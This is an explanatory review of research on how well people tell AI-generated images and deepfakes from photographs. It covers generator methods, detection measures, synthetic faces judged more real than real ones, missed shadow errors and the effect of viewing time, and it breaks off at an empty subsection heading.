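# How people judge AI-generated images, and what that means for deepfake risk

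## What synthetic images are and how people's judgement of them is measured

A synthetic image is a picture made wholly or largely by a generative model, a computer program that has learned from many existing pictures how to produce new ones. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered picture, video or sound recording that shows a person doing or saying something they did not, or an event that did not happen. Psychologists and computer scientists study how well people can tell these from real ones, and their results bear on fraud, political deception and how far anyone can trust a real photograph.

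One of the best-known cases is a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*, a Chicago construction worker named Pablo Xavier made it for fun with Midjourney, a program that turns a written description into a picture. Snopes traced it to a gallery of four images on a Reddit forum for Midjourney users' work, and dated its spread to 25 March 2023. Hyperallergic's *AI-Generated “Dope Francis” Fools the Internet* reported that it spread widely when an unrelated Twitter user posted one of the four without context.

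The picture of the Pope had obvious errors, including a smeared hand, misshapen glasses and a blurry cross, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Mahadevan (2023), who directs a project that teaches people to spot misinformation, missed the hand and later told his wife about the coat. He also reports that nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered a poll by the science influencer Hank Green had fallen for the picture, though the share is rough because the poll reached only Green's audience. Yet pictures of Donald Trump under arrest, which were made with the same program and circulated the week before, fooled fewer people. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) find the same kinds of flaw in both: distorted hands and faces, objects held in impossible ways, and shadows that do not fit. The quality of the picture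 therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, pointed out that people could check the arrest against the news, which would have covered little else, whereas they could judge the coat only by asking themselves whether the Pope might wear one.

### How generators make pictures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a mixture of these pictures and real photographs and scores how likely each is to be real. Training improves the discriminator's scoring while adjusting the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator scores less accurately. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the method, likens the generator to a forger who has no access to real images and learns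 only from the discriminator. Neither network is given any rules of anatomy, and the artifacts (visible errors that reveal a synthetic image) reflect this. Early faces from StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, had mismatched halves and irises of different colours. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced another fault, blobs like water droplets, to a single step in the generator and removed it by redesigning that step. Their StyleGAN2 removed the most obvious errors, but *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (2020) still found faults in backgrounds, hair and eyes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *GAN-generated Faces Detection*, report irregular pupils in faces from every GAN known at the time.

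A diffusion model learns from pictures to which its developers have added increasing amounts of random noise. At each noise level, the network learns to predict what to remove. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 25 to 1,000 steps. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the computation this takes by running the steps on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size. They also added text input, using an encoder that turns the written prompt into numbers that guide the network as it removes the noise.

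Kamali and colleagues sort the artifacts of diffusion models, as of 2024, into five kinds:

- anatomical, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck
- stylistic, such as waxy skin or the lighting of a film still
- functional, such as slack guitar strings, garbled lettering or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket
- physical, such as shadows that fall in different directions
- sociocultural, such as soldiers in hats that their army does not wear

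Of the 218 harder pictures examined closely, 59% had functional errors, the most common type, and 51% had anatomical ones. But 61% of viewers' comments mentioned anatomy, and only 21% mentioned functional errors. The comparison is loose, because the comments also covered easier pictures and were sorted by a language model. Still, people seem to check hands and faces more than the things around them.

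A face swap starts from a real recording and replaces part of it. In the original method, one encoder compresses the faces of two people, A and B, into a shared code for features such as pose and expression. Two decoders each learn to rebuild one person's face from that code. If the software passes a frame of B through the encoder and then through A's decoder, it produces A's face with B's expression. The software then blends this face into the original frame, as *FaceForensics++* (2019) describes. The original method needs fresh training for every pair of people, but many later ones, which use GANs or diffusion models, do not. Because everything outside the face is camera footage, many of the errors appear where the generated face meets the original footage. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods and found seams at the edge of the face,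 mismatched skin tones, distorted mouths and, in video, instability from one frame to the next.

### Four meanings of being fooled

Saying that a picture fooled someone can mean that they failed to identify it as AI-generated when asked, that they didn't notice this unprompted, that they believed what it showed, or that it moved them. People often cite an experiment on one of these as if its results applied to another.

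Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, distinguished between identifying a deepfake when asked to look for one and noticing one unprompted. They showed about 1,100 people in Britain short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five genuine clips, and another saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. The researchers told neither group about deepfakes beforehand, and afterwards asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. In the group that saw only genuine clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% in the group that saw the deepfake, so there is no sign that people noticed the fake.

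A further group learned in advance that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. These viewers probably had some ability to detect it, although only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, close to the 20% expected from picking one clip at random. Nearly half the group picked more than one clip, which counted as a failure even if the deepfake was among them. Of those who picked a single clip, roughly two in five must have picked the right one, about twice the rate of chance. Viewers who weren't warned showed no sign of using this ability.

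People form beliefs about the world from an image, as well as about the image itself. Xavier came across posts that attacked the Catholic Church for wasteful spending and cited the coat in his pictures as evidence. Belief and detection also do not always match. A viewer may mistake a synthetic picture for a photograph but reject the story attached to it, or may know that the picture is synthetic and still think it fairly represents how its subject lives.

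Being moved covers amusement, anger, liking and the urge to share. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* offers a neat case where it parts from detection. The experiment used 50 pairs of artworks, one of each pair by a person and one by a computer. People who knew nothing about their origin preferred the computer's work more often than not. A separate group, asked which of the two a computer had made, could tell better than chance. The works differed in ways that people could see, then, and this did not put viewers off. (Nobody told the first group what they were looking at, so the result leaves open whether they would have liked the pictures as much had they known.)

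### How researchers score detection

Most results in this field measure how well people detect synthetic images when asked to. In the standard task, a viewer sees one image at a time and answers "real" or "synthetic". Kamali and colleagues ran this task on a public website with more than 50,000 participants, who were right about 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a smaller version with deliberately difficult portraits, in which participants scored 54%, close to chance. Scores vary this widely across the literature.

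The alternative is a side-by-side task, in which the viewer sees two images, knows that exactly one is synthetic, and says which. A general tendency to trust pictures cannot affect the score, so the task is a cleaner measure of how well people can tell synthetic images from real ones. It is also less realistic, because a synthetic picture on social media does not appear next to a real one for comparison.

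That habit matters a lot in the one-image task. A person who always answers "real", without looking, gets every photograph right and every synthetic image wrong, which gives a score of 50% if the test contains equal numbers of each. Researchers therefore measure two rates separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic images the viewer calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real images the viewer calls synthetic.

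Signal detection theory turns these rates into separate measures of skill and habit. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that, in perception generally, evidence varies from one occasion to the next. When someone judges whether images are synthetic, each image gives a stronger or weaker impression of fakeness. The impressions from real images form one bell curve, and those from synthetic images form another that overlaps it. The viewer sets a threshold and answers "synthetic" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between those centres.

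d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the viewer cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. A positive c means the viewer leans towards answering "real".

Consider two viewers who take the same test, half of it real and half synthetic.

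| | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer one | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Viewer two | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The two viewers are equally accurate. Viewer one has no leaning. Viewer two answers "real" four times out of five and misses 70% of the synthetic images, but is better at telling real and synthetic images apart. In the side-by-side task, where leaning doesn't affect the result, the theory predicts a score of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. This is 64% for viewer one and 70% for viewer two. A report that gave only hit rates would therefore rank the viewers in the wrong order, and one that gave only accuracy would miss the difference between them.

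Sensitivity can also fall below zero. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary viewers labelled only about 30% of the synthetic faces synthetic, and they labelled real faces synthetic more often than that. Their average d′ was close to −0.5. Guessing would give a value near zero, so something in the faces misled them.

Comparing studies requires checking which answer each one counts as a hit. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, an experiment on synthetic speech, counts a hit when a listener calls a human voice human. Counting correct "synthetic" answers as hits instead would leave d′ unchanged but reverse the sign of c, so a negative c in this experiment means a tendency to answer "human".

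### Why fakes seem obvious

Many people are confident that they can spot synthetic images. Pavão suggests that this is because they remember the times they guessed right and don't notice the times a picture fooled them. They remember the fakes they missed as photographs, so the fakes they recall are the ones that seemed obvious.

Suppose viewer two scrolls through 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are synthetic. At the rates in the table, viewer two catches 15, misses 35, and calls 95 real photographs fake. Unless somebody corrects these mistakes, viewer two will believe they caught 110 fakes and won't know of any misses, though only 14% of those 110 pictures are synthetic. When synthetic pictures are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits. Lewis and colleagues give the general formula: if a share π of all pictures is synthetic, the chance that a picture the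 viewer calls synthetic really is synthetic equals Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)].

Pavão's experiment did not measure how well participants thought they had done, so it does not test this account of memory. The evidence for the overconfidence itself is better. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites work by Köbis and colleagues in which people overestimated their ability to tell deepfakes from real videos. Lewis and colleagues found no correlation between people's confidence in their ability and whether they picked out the Cruise deepfake.

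How obvious a synthetic image is depends partly on the picture. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, some synthetic images were recognized by 99% of viewers, and the hardest one by only 32%. It also depends on the viewer. *AI Images vs. Real Photographs* found that some people took certain features as evidence of a genuine photo while others took the same features as signs of AI. Even for one viewer, it can depend on the moment. Mahadevan glanced at the picture of the Pope and believed it, but later called the Pope's hand a telltale sign that a quick glance would reveal.

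There are three competing explanations for why people respond to synthetic pictures as if they were photographs: they cannot see the difference, they could see it but do not look for it, or they do not need the picture to be real. People also disagree about how much harm follows. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has warned that deepfakes may be the most damaging use of AI in the near term, whereas Mahadevan thought in 2023 that conspiracy theories and genuine videos taken out of context were a much bigger threat. Others worry most that people will dismiss real recordings as fake.

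## The view that people cannot see the difference

The simplest explanation for why people mistake synthetic images for photographs is that the two look alike. On this view, people are limited by their vision, so being careful or suspicious doesn't help much. The strong version of this view is that the best synthetic images contain nothing a human eye could use to tell them from photographs. The weaker version is that differences remain, but people draw the wrong conclusion from them or cannot combine them. The weaker version has much better evidence, most of it from studies of faces.

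### Detection scores over time

People find newer AI-generated images harder to identify than older ones. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 about 54% of the time.

These appear to be hit rates, so the skill behind them depends on the false-alarm rate. If viewers also call 46% of real photographs synthetic, a hit rate of 54% gives a d′ of 0.20, which is close to guessing. If they call only 25% of photographs synthetic, d′ is 0.77, a modest but real skill. The fall in d′ can be calculated without knowing the false-alarm rate, provided that viewers judged the old and new images alongside the same photographs. The false-alarm rate is then the same for both and cancels out, so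 d′ fell by z(71%) − z(54%), or about 0.45.

Pavão took photographs of men and women from a large collection of captioned web images and used the captions as prompts for Midjourney version 7, running each prompt several times and keeping the most realistic results. The 165 participants recognized 52% of the synthetic images and 56% of the photographs, for an overall accuracy of 54%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.19 and almost no bias toward either answer. Many participants joined through personal and professional networks, so they probably knew more about AI than the public does.

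The results for individual images don't look like guesswork, even though the overall score was close to 50%. Accuracy ranged from 26% on the most deceptive image to 87% on the easiest. With about 39 judgements per image and a 54% chance of being right on each, luck alone would have produced accuracies from roughly 33% to 75% across the 120 images. The actual range is wider, so viewers must have been responding to something in the pictures, and in some cases it led most of them to the wrong answer.

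### Synthetic faces that people take for human more often than photographs

Research on faces has done the most to explain such shared mistakes. Much of it builds on Nightingale and Farid (2022), who tested people on photographs and on faces from StyleGAN2. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) summarize the results in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*. In the first experiment, 315 people each judged 128 faces and were right 48.2% of the time. In another, 223 people rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones. StyleGAN2 dates from 2019, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the faces many times.

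In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and found that the average of 48.2% combined different results for White faces and other faces. Participants judged 69.5% of the White synthetic faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the photographs of White people. Miller and colleagues call this AI hyperrealism, meaning that people judge synthetic faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. For Black, East Asian and South Asian faces taken together, there was no real difference between synthetic faces (50.5%) and photographs (51.3%). The overall score fell just short of chance because White faces made up only a quarter of the set.

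They then repeated the test with 124 White residents of the United States, aged 18 to 50. Each participant saw 100 White faces one at a time, with no time limit. StyleGAN2 generated half of the faces, and the other half were photographs matched to them as closely as possible for features such as sex, posture and expression. The backgrounds were plain or blurred, and none of the synthetic faces had obvious artifacts. Participants judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces human, but only 51.1% of the real ones, and their average d′ was −0.49. The three faces most often judged human were all synthetic, and 93% of the people who saw the top one thought it was human.

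With a d′ that far below zero, participants must have detected a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round. Their confidence fits this reading. Participants who made more errors on synthetic faces were more confident about them (a correlation of 0.39), whereas with photographs, the more accurate participants were more confident. For 59% of participants, confidence was a misleading guide to whether they were right. Miller and colleagues describe this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that viewers treat some quality of a face as a sign of a real person when it is actually a sign of a synthetic one. The more of that quality a face has, the more confident they would be, and the more likely to be wrong. As this explanation would predict, 51% of participants had both a negative d′ and misleading confidence.

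### Which features people misread

To find out what misled people, Miller and colleagues started from face-space theory, which treats each face as a point in a space whose many dimensions are the ways faces vary. An average face lies at the centre, where most faces cluster, and distinctive faces lie further out. Faces near the centre have many close neighbours, so people confuse them more easily and remember them less well, but also find them more familiar and more attractive. A generator that learns the most common patterns in its training pictures should produce faces that lie closer to the centre than real ones do. About 69% of the faces that StyleGAN2 learned from were White, so this effect could be strongest for White faces.

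In a second experiment, 610 people each rated the faces on one of 14 attributes, without knowing that any were synthetic. As the theory predicted, they rated the synthetic faces as more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the real faces. For each attribute, the researchers then multiplied the difference between synthetic and real faces by how strongly the attribute was associated with judging a face to be human in the first experiment. The product estimates how much the attribute helped or hurt people's judgement, and a negative value means that it pushed them towards the wrong answer.

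Proportions misled viewers most. Synthetic faces looked better proportioned, and viewers took good proportions as a sign that a face was real (−0.47). They made the same mistake with faces that looked familiar (−0.11) or forgettable (−0.10). Synthetic faces also looked more attractive, more symmetrical and more consistently lit, and viewers correctly treated these attributes as grounds for suspicion. But these three together contributed only 0.37, against −0.67 for the three that viewers misread.

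Averageness itself plays a smaller part in this than popular summaries suggest. The raters found synthetic faces more average, but averageness had no detectable influence on whether people called a face human once the other attributes were taken into account. Any effect it has comes through the qualities that accompany it, such as good proportions. The 14 attributes also leave much of the hyperrealism effect unexplained. In the paper's model, the total effect is −0.41, and slightly more than half of it (−0.22) does not pass through any of the 14 attributes, although Miller and colleagues write that the attributes account for most of the effect.

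The researchers gave a machine-learning classifier only people's average ratings of each face, and it sorted 94% of the 200 faces correctly. No single viewer had that much information, because the ratings for each face pooled the impressions of about 300 people, which removes most of the noise in any one person's view. Still, the strong form of the claim is wrong for these faces, because people could see the differences but didn't know what those differences meant.

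### People with exceptional face recognition

If most people misread a visible cue, super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, might still read it correctly. James Dunn of UNSW Sydney, Amy Dawel of the Australian National University (ANU) and their colleagues tested 36 of them alongside 89 other people. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the researchers first removed images with obvious flaws. People with average ability then did only slightly better than chance. Super-recognizers did slightly better than that, though some other participants outscored some of them. Participants were confident in their ability even when their scores did not justify it.

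The super-recognizers differed in their greater sensitivity to faces that were unusually average, symmetrical and well proportioned, which Dawel calls "too good to be true". Miller and colleagues studied much the same qualities and found that good proportions misled their participants most. The same impression can therefore lead viewers to judge a face real or synthetic, depending on what they believe about synthetic faces.

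ANU presents the finding as one about the most advanced face generators, but *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes what appears to be the same experiment and identifies the generator as StyleGAN2. It adds that the super-recognizers' confidence did correlate with their accuracy. The paper's own experiment used the later StyleGAN3 and again found that super-recognizers had a limited advantage. They correctly identified 41% of the synthetic faces, about ten percentage points more than ordinary viewers did.

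Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* why skill at recognizing faces carries over so poorly to detecting synthetic ones. Recognizing a person depends on a stable memory of their face, built up over repeated encounters. Detecting a synthetic face may depend instead on noticing small departures from how faces usually look, so practice at recognizing people does not necessarily improve detection.

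### Other generators and other faces

Hyperrealism also occurs with image generators other than GANs and with sets of faces that are not mostly White. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) took 96 of Nightingale and Farid's photographs, split equally among Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. They asked ChatGPT to make a similar picture of a new, fictional person from each one. Because the results were of higher quality than many of the photographs, they adjusted the colour, contrast and blur to match. The 110 participants were right 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50. They accepted about 80% of the synthetic faces as real, compared with about 62% of the photographs.

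The design may have encouraged people to answer "real". Participants knew that the test included a few obviously computer-generated images as attention checks, and these distorted faces may have led them to expect every fake to look distorted. But this expectation would raise the number of "real" answers for both real and fake images, so it cannot by itself push d′ below zero. The participants were also not answering at random. The photographs they found hard to accept as real were largely the ones that Nightingale and Farid's participants had found hard, with a correlation of 0.66.

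Kramer and colleagues also made pictures of celebrities. These should be harder to fake, because viewers who know a face can compare the picture with their memory of it as well as with photographs in general. The paper's title states the conclusion that even these pictures are indistinguishable from real photographs.

Other recent experiments found no hyperrealism. Ivory and colleagues showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 a mixture of 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, again from four ethnic groups. Each face appeared for only 2.75 seconds. Participants were right 65% of the time, with a d′ of 0.85. They had seen four labelled examples of each kind beforehand, which may have helped. They also rated the photographs as slightly more average than the synthetic faces, the reverse of what Miller and colleagues had found with StyleGAN2.

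The effect does not always appear with White faces either. Sulimani and colleagues tested 54 people on White faces only, using photographs from a research database and synthetic faces from a commercial website. They converted every image to greyscale and cropped it to an oval that left out the hair. Participants classified about 65% of each kind correctly and did not favour either answer. They had already seen every face twice in other tasks, so the score may overstate how well people do at first sight.

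| Experiment | Synthetic faces | Synthetic faces judged real | Photographs judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White | 66% | 51% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT, four ethnic groups | 80% | 62% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly, four ethnic groups | 43% | 74% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Commercial website, White | 35% | 65% |

The results do not vary consistently with the ethnicity of the faces or the age of the generator. Hyperrealism seems to depend on the particular set of pictures, and nobody has yet shown which features of a set produce it.

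One of the earlier tasks in Sulimani and colleagues' experiment nevertheless supports part of the face-space account, although the researchers interpret it differently. Participants rated a series of faces for attractiveness, then saw pairs of faces and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 65.5% of the time when both faces were synthetic, compared with 74.8% when both were real. The overall result seems to contradict the idea that synthetic faces are forgettable, because participants were right more often when the face they had seen before was synthetic (72.9%) than when it was real (66.6%), but this advantage came entirely from pairs that mixed the two kinds. In those pairs, participants chose the synthetic face 80% of the time when they had seen it before and 42% of the time when they had seen the real one.

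People seem to have been worse at telling synthetic faces apart in memory, but more inclined to say they had seen one before. This is what we would expect if synthetic faces lie close together near the centre of face-space, where faces feel familiar and are easy to confuse.

### Errors in lighting, shadows and reflections

An explanation based on faces cannot account for mistakes about pictures without faces. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online game in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* The players were right 62% of the time overall. They did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. If misreading faces were the main problem, portraits should have been the hardest.

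One reason may be that a landscape has fewer parts that must look a particular way. A hand with six fingers is wrong, whereas a hill or a row of windows can take almost any shape. But the light in a scene must follow geometric rules. If the sun or a single lamp lights a street, lines drawn from points on the shadows through the points on the objects that cast them must all meet at one point when extended, or run parallel. The same is true of lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror. Anyone can check this with a ruler, but experiments that predate today's image generators suggest that people do not make this check by eye.

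Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2005), in *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, asked people to find an object lit from a different direction from those around it. In earlier experiments such an object had stood out at once, but the objects all faced the same way, so the odd one also had a different pattern of light and dark. When the objects faced different ways, people did poorly. They were also poor at noticing inconsistent lighting in images of real scenes. The researchers concluded that vision estimates the direction of light locally and does not check whether the estimates agree across the scene.

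Farid and Bravo (2010), in *Image Forensic Analyses That Elude the Human Visual System*, found that viewers were bad at detecting simple geometric errors in shadows, reflections and perspective that a computer could find by calculation. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) ran seven experiments on manipulated shadows and reflections, reported in *Can People Detect Errors in Shadows and Reflections?* People noticed large errors more often than small ones, but they performed poorly overall.

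This explains how an error can survive careful inspection. Each shadow looks right by itself, and the mistake lies only in how the shadows relate to one another, so a viewer can study each one at length without finding anything wrong. The idea applies less well to single faces, where the lighting helped people slightly. The raters in Miller and colleagues' second experiment thought the synthetic faces were more consistently lit than the photographs, and other viewers treated consistent lighting as a reason for suspicion. But viewers can judge this from how tidy a portrait looks, without comparing distant parts of a scene.

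The older experiments used pictures in which researchers had introduced only one particular error. Synthetic images often contain several errors of different kinds, and a viewer needs to notice only one. The experiments offer a good explanation for why people overlook impossible shadows, but they do not show how often people will mistake a whole synthetic scene for a photograph.

### The effect of choosing difficult images

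Near-chance scores often come from images that researchers chose because they were convincing. Pavão kept the best of several attempts, the StyleGAN2 faces in Miller and colleagues' experiments had passed a check for artifacts, and Dunn's team removed faces with obvious flaws. The scores therefore reflect what a generator can produce when a person selects from its output, and are much weaker evidence about its typical picture.

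Pavão, like Miller and colleagues, defends testing people on the best synthetic pictures because people who use such pictures also choose the best ones. This is a fair defence for fraud. Someone who needs one face for a false profile can generate hundreds and keep the most convincing, so the images that matter are those hardest to recognise as synthetic.

The selection is one-sided, however. Researchers discard synthetic faces that look odd, but may keep photographs of real people with unusual faces. This could raise the share of synthetic faces that people accept as real, relative to photographs, and so make hyperrealism look stronger than it is. Miller and colleagues reply that the screening was the same for faces of every race, yet only White faces produced the effect. Screening therefore cannot be the whole cause, but this leaves open how large the effect would be in an unscreened set.

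Two further results suggest that an inability to see the difference can explain only part of the problem. In Pavão's experiment, people were more accurate when they took longer over an image, which should not happen if there are no visible differences to find. Many successful fakes were also easy to detect. The picture of the Pope, for instance, had errors that were easy to see for anyone who looked for them.

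## The view that people could see the difference but do not look

People often don't mention errors in AI-generated images that anyone could see. In *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people*, Robbins (2025) describes a social media feed of beautifully designed tiny homes where AI-generated pictures began to appear. Many showed staircases that led nowhere or a sink inside another sink, yet commenters rarely pointed this out and instead admired the look of the rooms. Robbins, who studies how people search for things by eye, guesses that people both failed to notice the errors and did not care.

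A sink inside another sink is an easy flaw to see. The people who missed it probably formed an impression of the whole room, liked it and moved on. If most misjudgments happen this way, asking people whether a picture is synthetic should prompt them to use skills they do not use while scrolling. Giving them longer to look should also help, at least with pictures that have visible flaws.

### What a glance takes in

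People can tell a kitchen from a street within a fraction of a second. Psychologists call this first impression the gist of a scene. It depends on the overall layout and a few large objects, and people form it before they look closely at the parts. *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization* describes an experiment in which participants saw real scenes and GAN-generated scenes for either 50 or 500 milliseconds and tried to pick out the real ones. The synthetic scenes looked real at first glance, mainly because of their anchor objects, which are large fixtures, such as a bed or a cooker, that predict where smaller things will be. A generator that puts the worktop, cupboards and sink roughly where they belong therefore supplies much of what people take in at a glance, even if it draws a second basin inside the first.

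Robbins compares attention to a zoom lens. People can take in a wide view coarsely or a small area in detail, and when they scroll, they take the wide view. They also miss things in plain view when they are busy with something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a famous experiment, many people who were counting the passes in a film of a basketball game failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players. Robbins thinks people miss a sixth finger in a synthetic picture in the same way.

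The comparison works better for some errors than others. The gorilla is obvious once someone mentions it, and so is a sixth finger or a nested sink. But people tend to overlook an impossible shadow even when they are searching for mistakes.

People may also notice an error without suspecting that the image is fake. Kamali and colleagues cite work by Wöhler and colleagues in which viewers noticed artifacts but rarely connected them with manipulation. Real photographs also contain plenty of oddities. A smeared hand could be motion blur, and waxy skin could be a beauty filter.

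### Why the question does not come up

People inspect a picture more closely when they have a reason to doubt it, and usually they have none. Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe one another unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, doubting a message does not occur to them. Levine once regarded this as lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down if everyone checked everything. But believing by default also makes people easy to deceive sometimes.

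Levine developed the theory for messages between people, so applying it to pictures is an extension, though a natural one. It fits how differently people reacted to the fake images from March 2023. People had a reason to doubt Trump's arrest because the news did not report it, but they had no comparable reason to doubt the Pope's coat.

Suspicion weakens the tendency to believe but does not remove it. In Levine's first experiment on deception, published with McCornack in 1990, even people whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards believing what they heard. The tendency therefore keeps people from wondering whether something is fake, and still inclines them to believe it when they do wonder. Laboratory tests mostly capture the second effect. As Ivory and colleagues point out, telling participants that some of the faces are synthetic makes them suspicious, so such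 tests may understate how readily people accept synthetic faces elsewhere.

Levine also thinks that watching for outward signs of lying makes people worse at detecting it, because the impression a person gives can be misleading. Similarly, looking carefully at a synthetic face doesn't help if viewers rely on the wrong feature, and many took good proportions as a sign that a face was real.

*Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) draws on the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, who holds that people trust pictures and sound more than text because pictures and sound resemble the world more closely. Sundar calls the underlying rule of thumb the realism heuristic, by which people judge something credible if it seems real. The rule worked well when almost everything that looked like a photograph came from a camera.

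In a field experiment in and around Delhi and Patna, researchers gave 180 people a false WhatsApp story as text, audio or video. On a seven-point scale, people rated the video versions 4.58 for credibility on average, compared with 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. People with little interest in the story's subject found video more credible, whereas those with a strong interest found the text and audio versions more credible. This is what one would expect if people judge by how something looks when they aren't thinking hard.

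A photograph can make a statement more believable without providing any evidence for it. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, discuss the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. People making a quick judgement accepted the claim more often when it appeared with a photo of a bowl of macadamia nuts. Psychologists call this effect truthiness, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth felt in the gut.

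In the experiments that first established the effect, students saw the names of little-known celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work. The same photographs made one group more likely to accept that the person was alive and another group more likely to accept that the person was dead. Short written descriptions of the photographs had a similar effect, so a special trust in photographs cannot be the main cause. The researchers suggest that any related detail makes it easier for people to imagine that a claim is true, and that people mistake this ease for evidence.

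*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect outlasts the few seconds in which people make the judgement. It does not appear in every experiment, though. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues added photographs to a misinformation experiment, in which people receive misleading details about something they have already seen. The misleading details distorted people's answers as usual, but the photographs did not make people answer "true" more often.

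Truthiness is less directly relevant to synthetic images than the truth default is, because the participants judged the statements, not the authenticity of the photographs. But a picture on social media usually comes with a caption, and if the picture makes the caption feel true, the viewer has less reason to wonder where the picture came from.

### What people find when they look

Kamali and colleagues measured how well people can tell AI-generated images from photographs when asked to. They generated more than 3,000 pictures with three diffusion models (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion) and kept 450 that they did not immediately recognize as synthetic. They showed these on a public website, mixed with 149 photographs of similar scenes. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors made 749,828 judgements, including those from a later phase with extra pictures. Most of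 the results come from the main phase, in which 37,568 people made 539,749 judgements.

The visitors were volunteers who had come to test themselves, and the website told them the right answer after each picture, so they probably did better than the public would. On the other hand, the researchers left out any picture that more than 90% of viewers got right, including 68 synthetic images.

Even on this harder set, people could often see the difference. Of the 15,205 visitors who judged at least ten pictures, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right. Only about 1% would have managed that by guessing.

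After a visitor's first five pictures, the website chose at random how long to show each new one. It announced any time limit beforehand.

| Time on screen | Synthetic images correctly identified | Share of synthetic images on which viewers did no better than guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

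(Kamali and colleagues describe the images in the last column once as falling below chance and once as consistent with guessing. The second description fits the averages better.)

Because viewing times were assigned at random, the improvement must come from the extra time. Pavão's finding that slower answers were more accurate is weaker evidence, since participants chose their own pace, averaging 7.3 seconds per image. Accuracy improved greatly for some pictures. On one synthetic image, it rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty. Kamali and colleagues picked this image as an example, and the average gain was far smaller.

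Longer viewing helped people most on pictures with functional errors, such as slack guitar strings. Accuracy on these pictures improved by 18% between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11% each for anatomical and stylistic errors. Functional errors tend to lie away from the main subject, and a viewer has to know how the object should work to spot them. The other two kinds of error, physical and sociocultural, appeared in only 20 and 12 of the 218 pictures that the researchers examined closely, too few for a useful comparison.

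Yet people were already right 72% of the time after one second. With the same accuracy on photographs, that gives a d′ of about 1.17. At 20 seconds, d′ was about 1.65, assuming that accuracy on photographs stayed at the 77% it had reached by five seconds. So people showed roughly 70% as much skill after one second as after 20. Ivory and colleagues, whose participants beat chance after 2.75 seconds, also suspect that longer viewing adds little. When people scroll, lack of time may matter less than not asking whether an image is synthetic, since even the visitors who had only a second knew that they were looking for synthetic images.

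#### Crowded scenes and selected pictures

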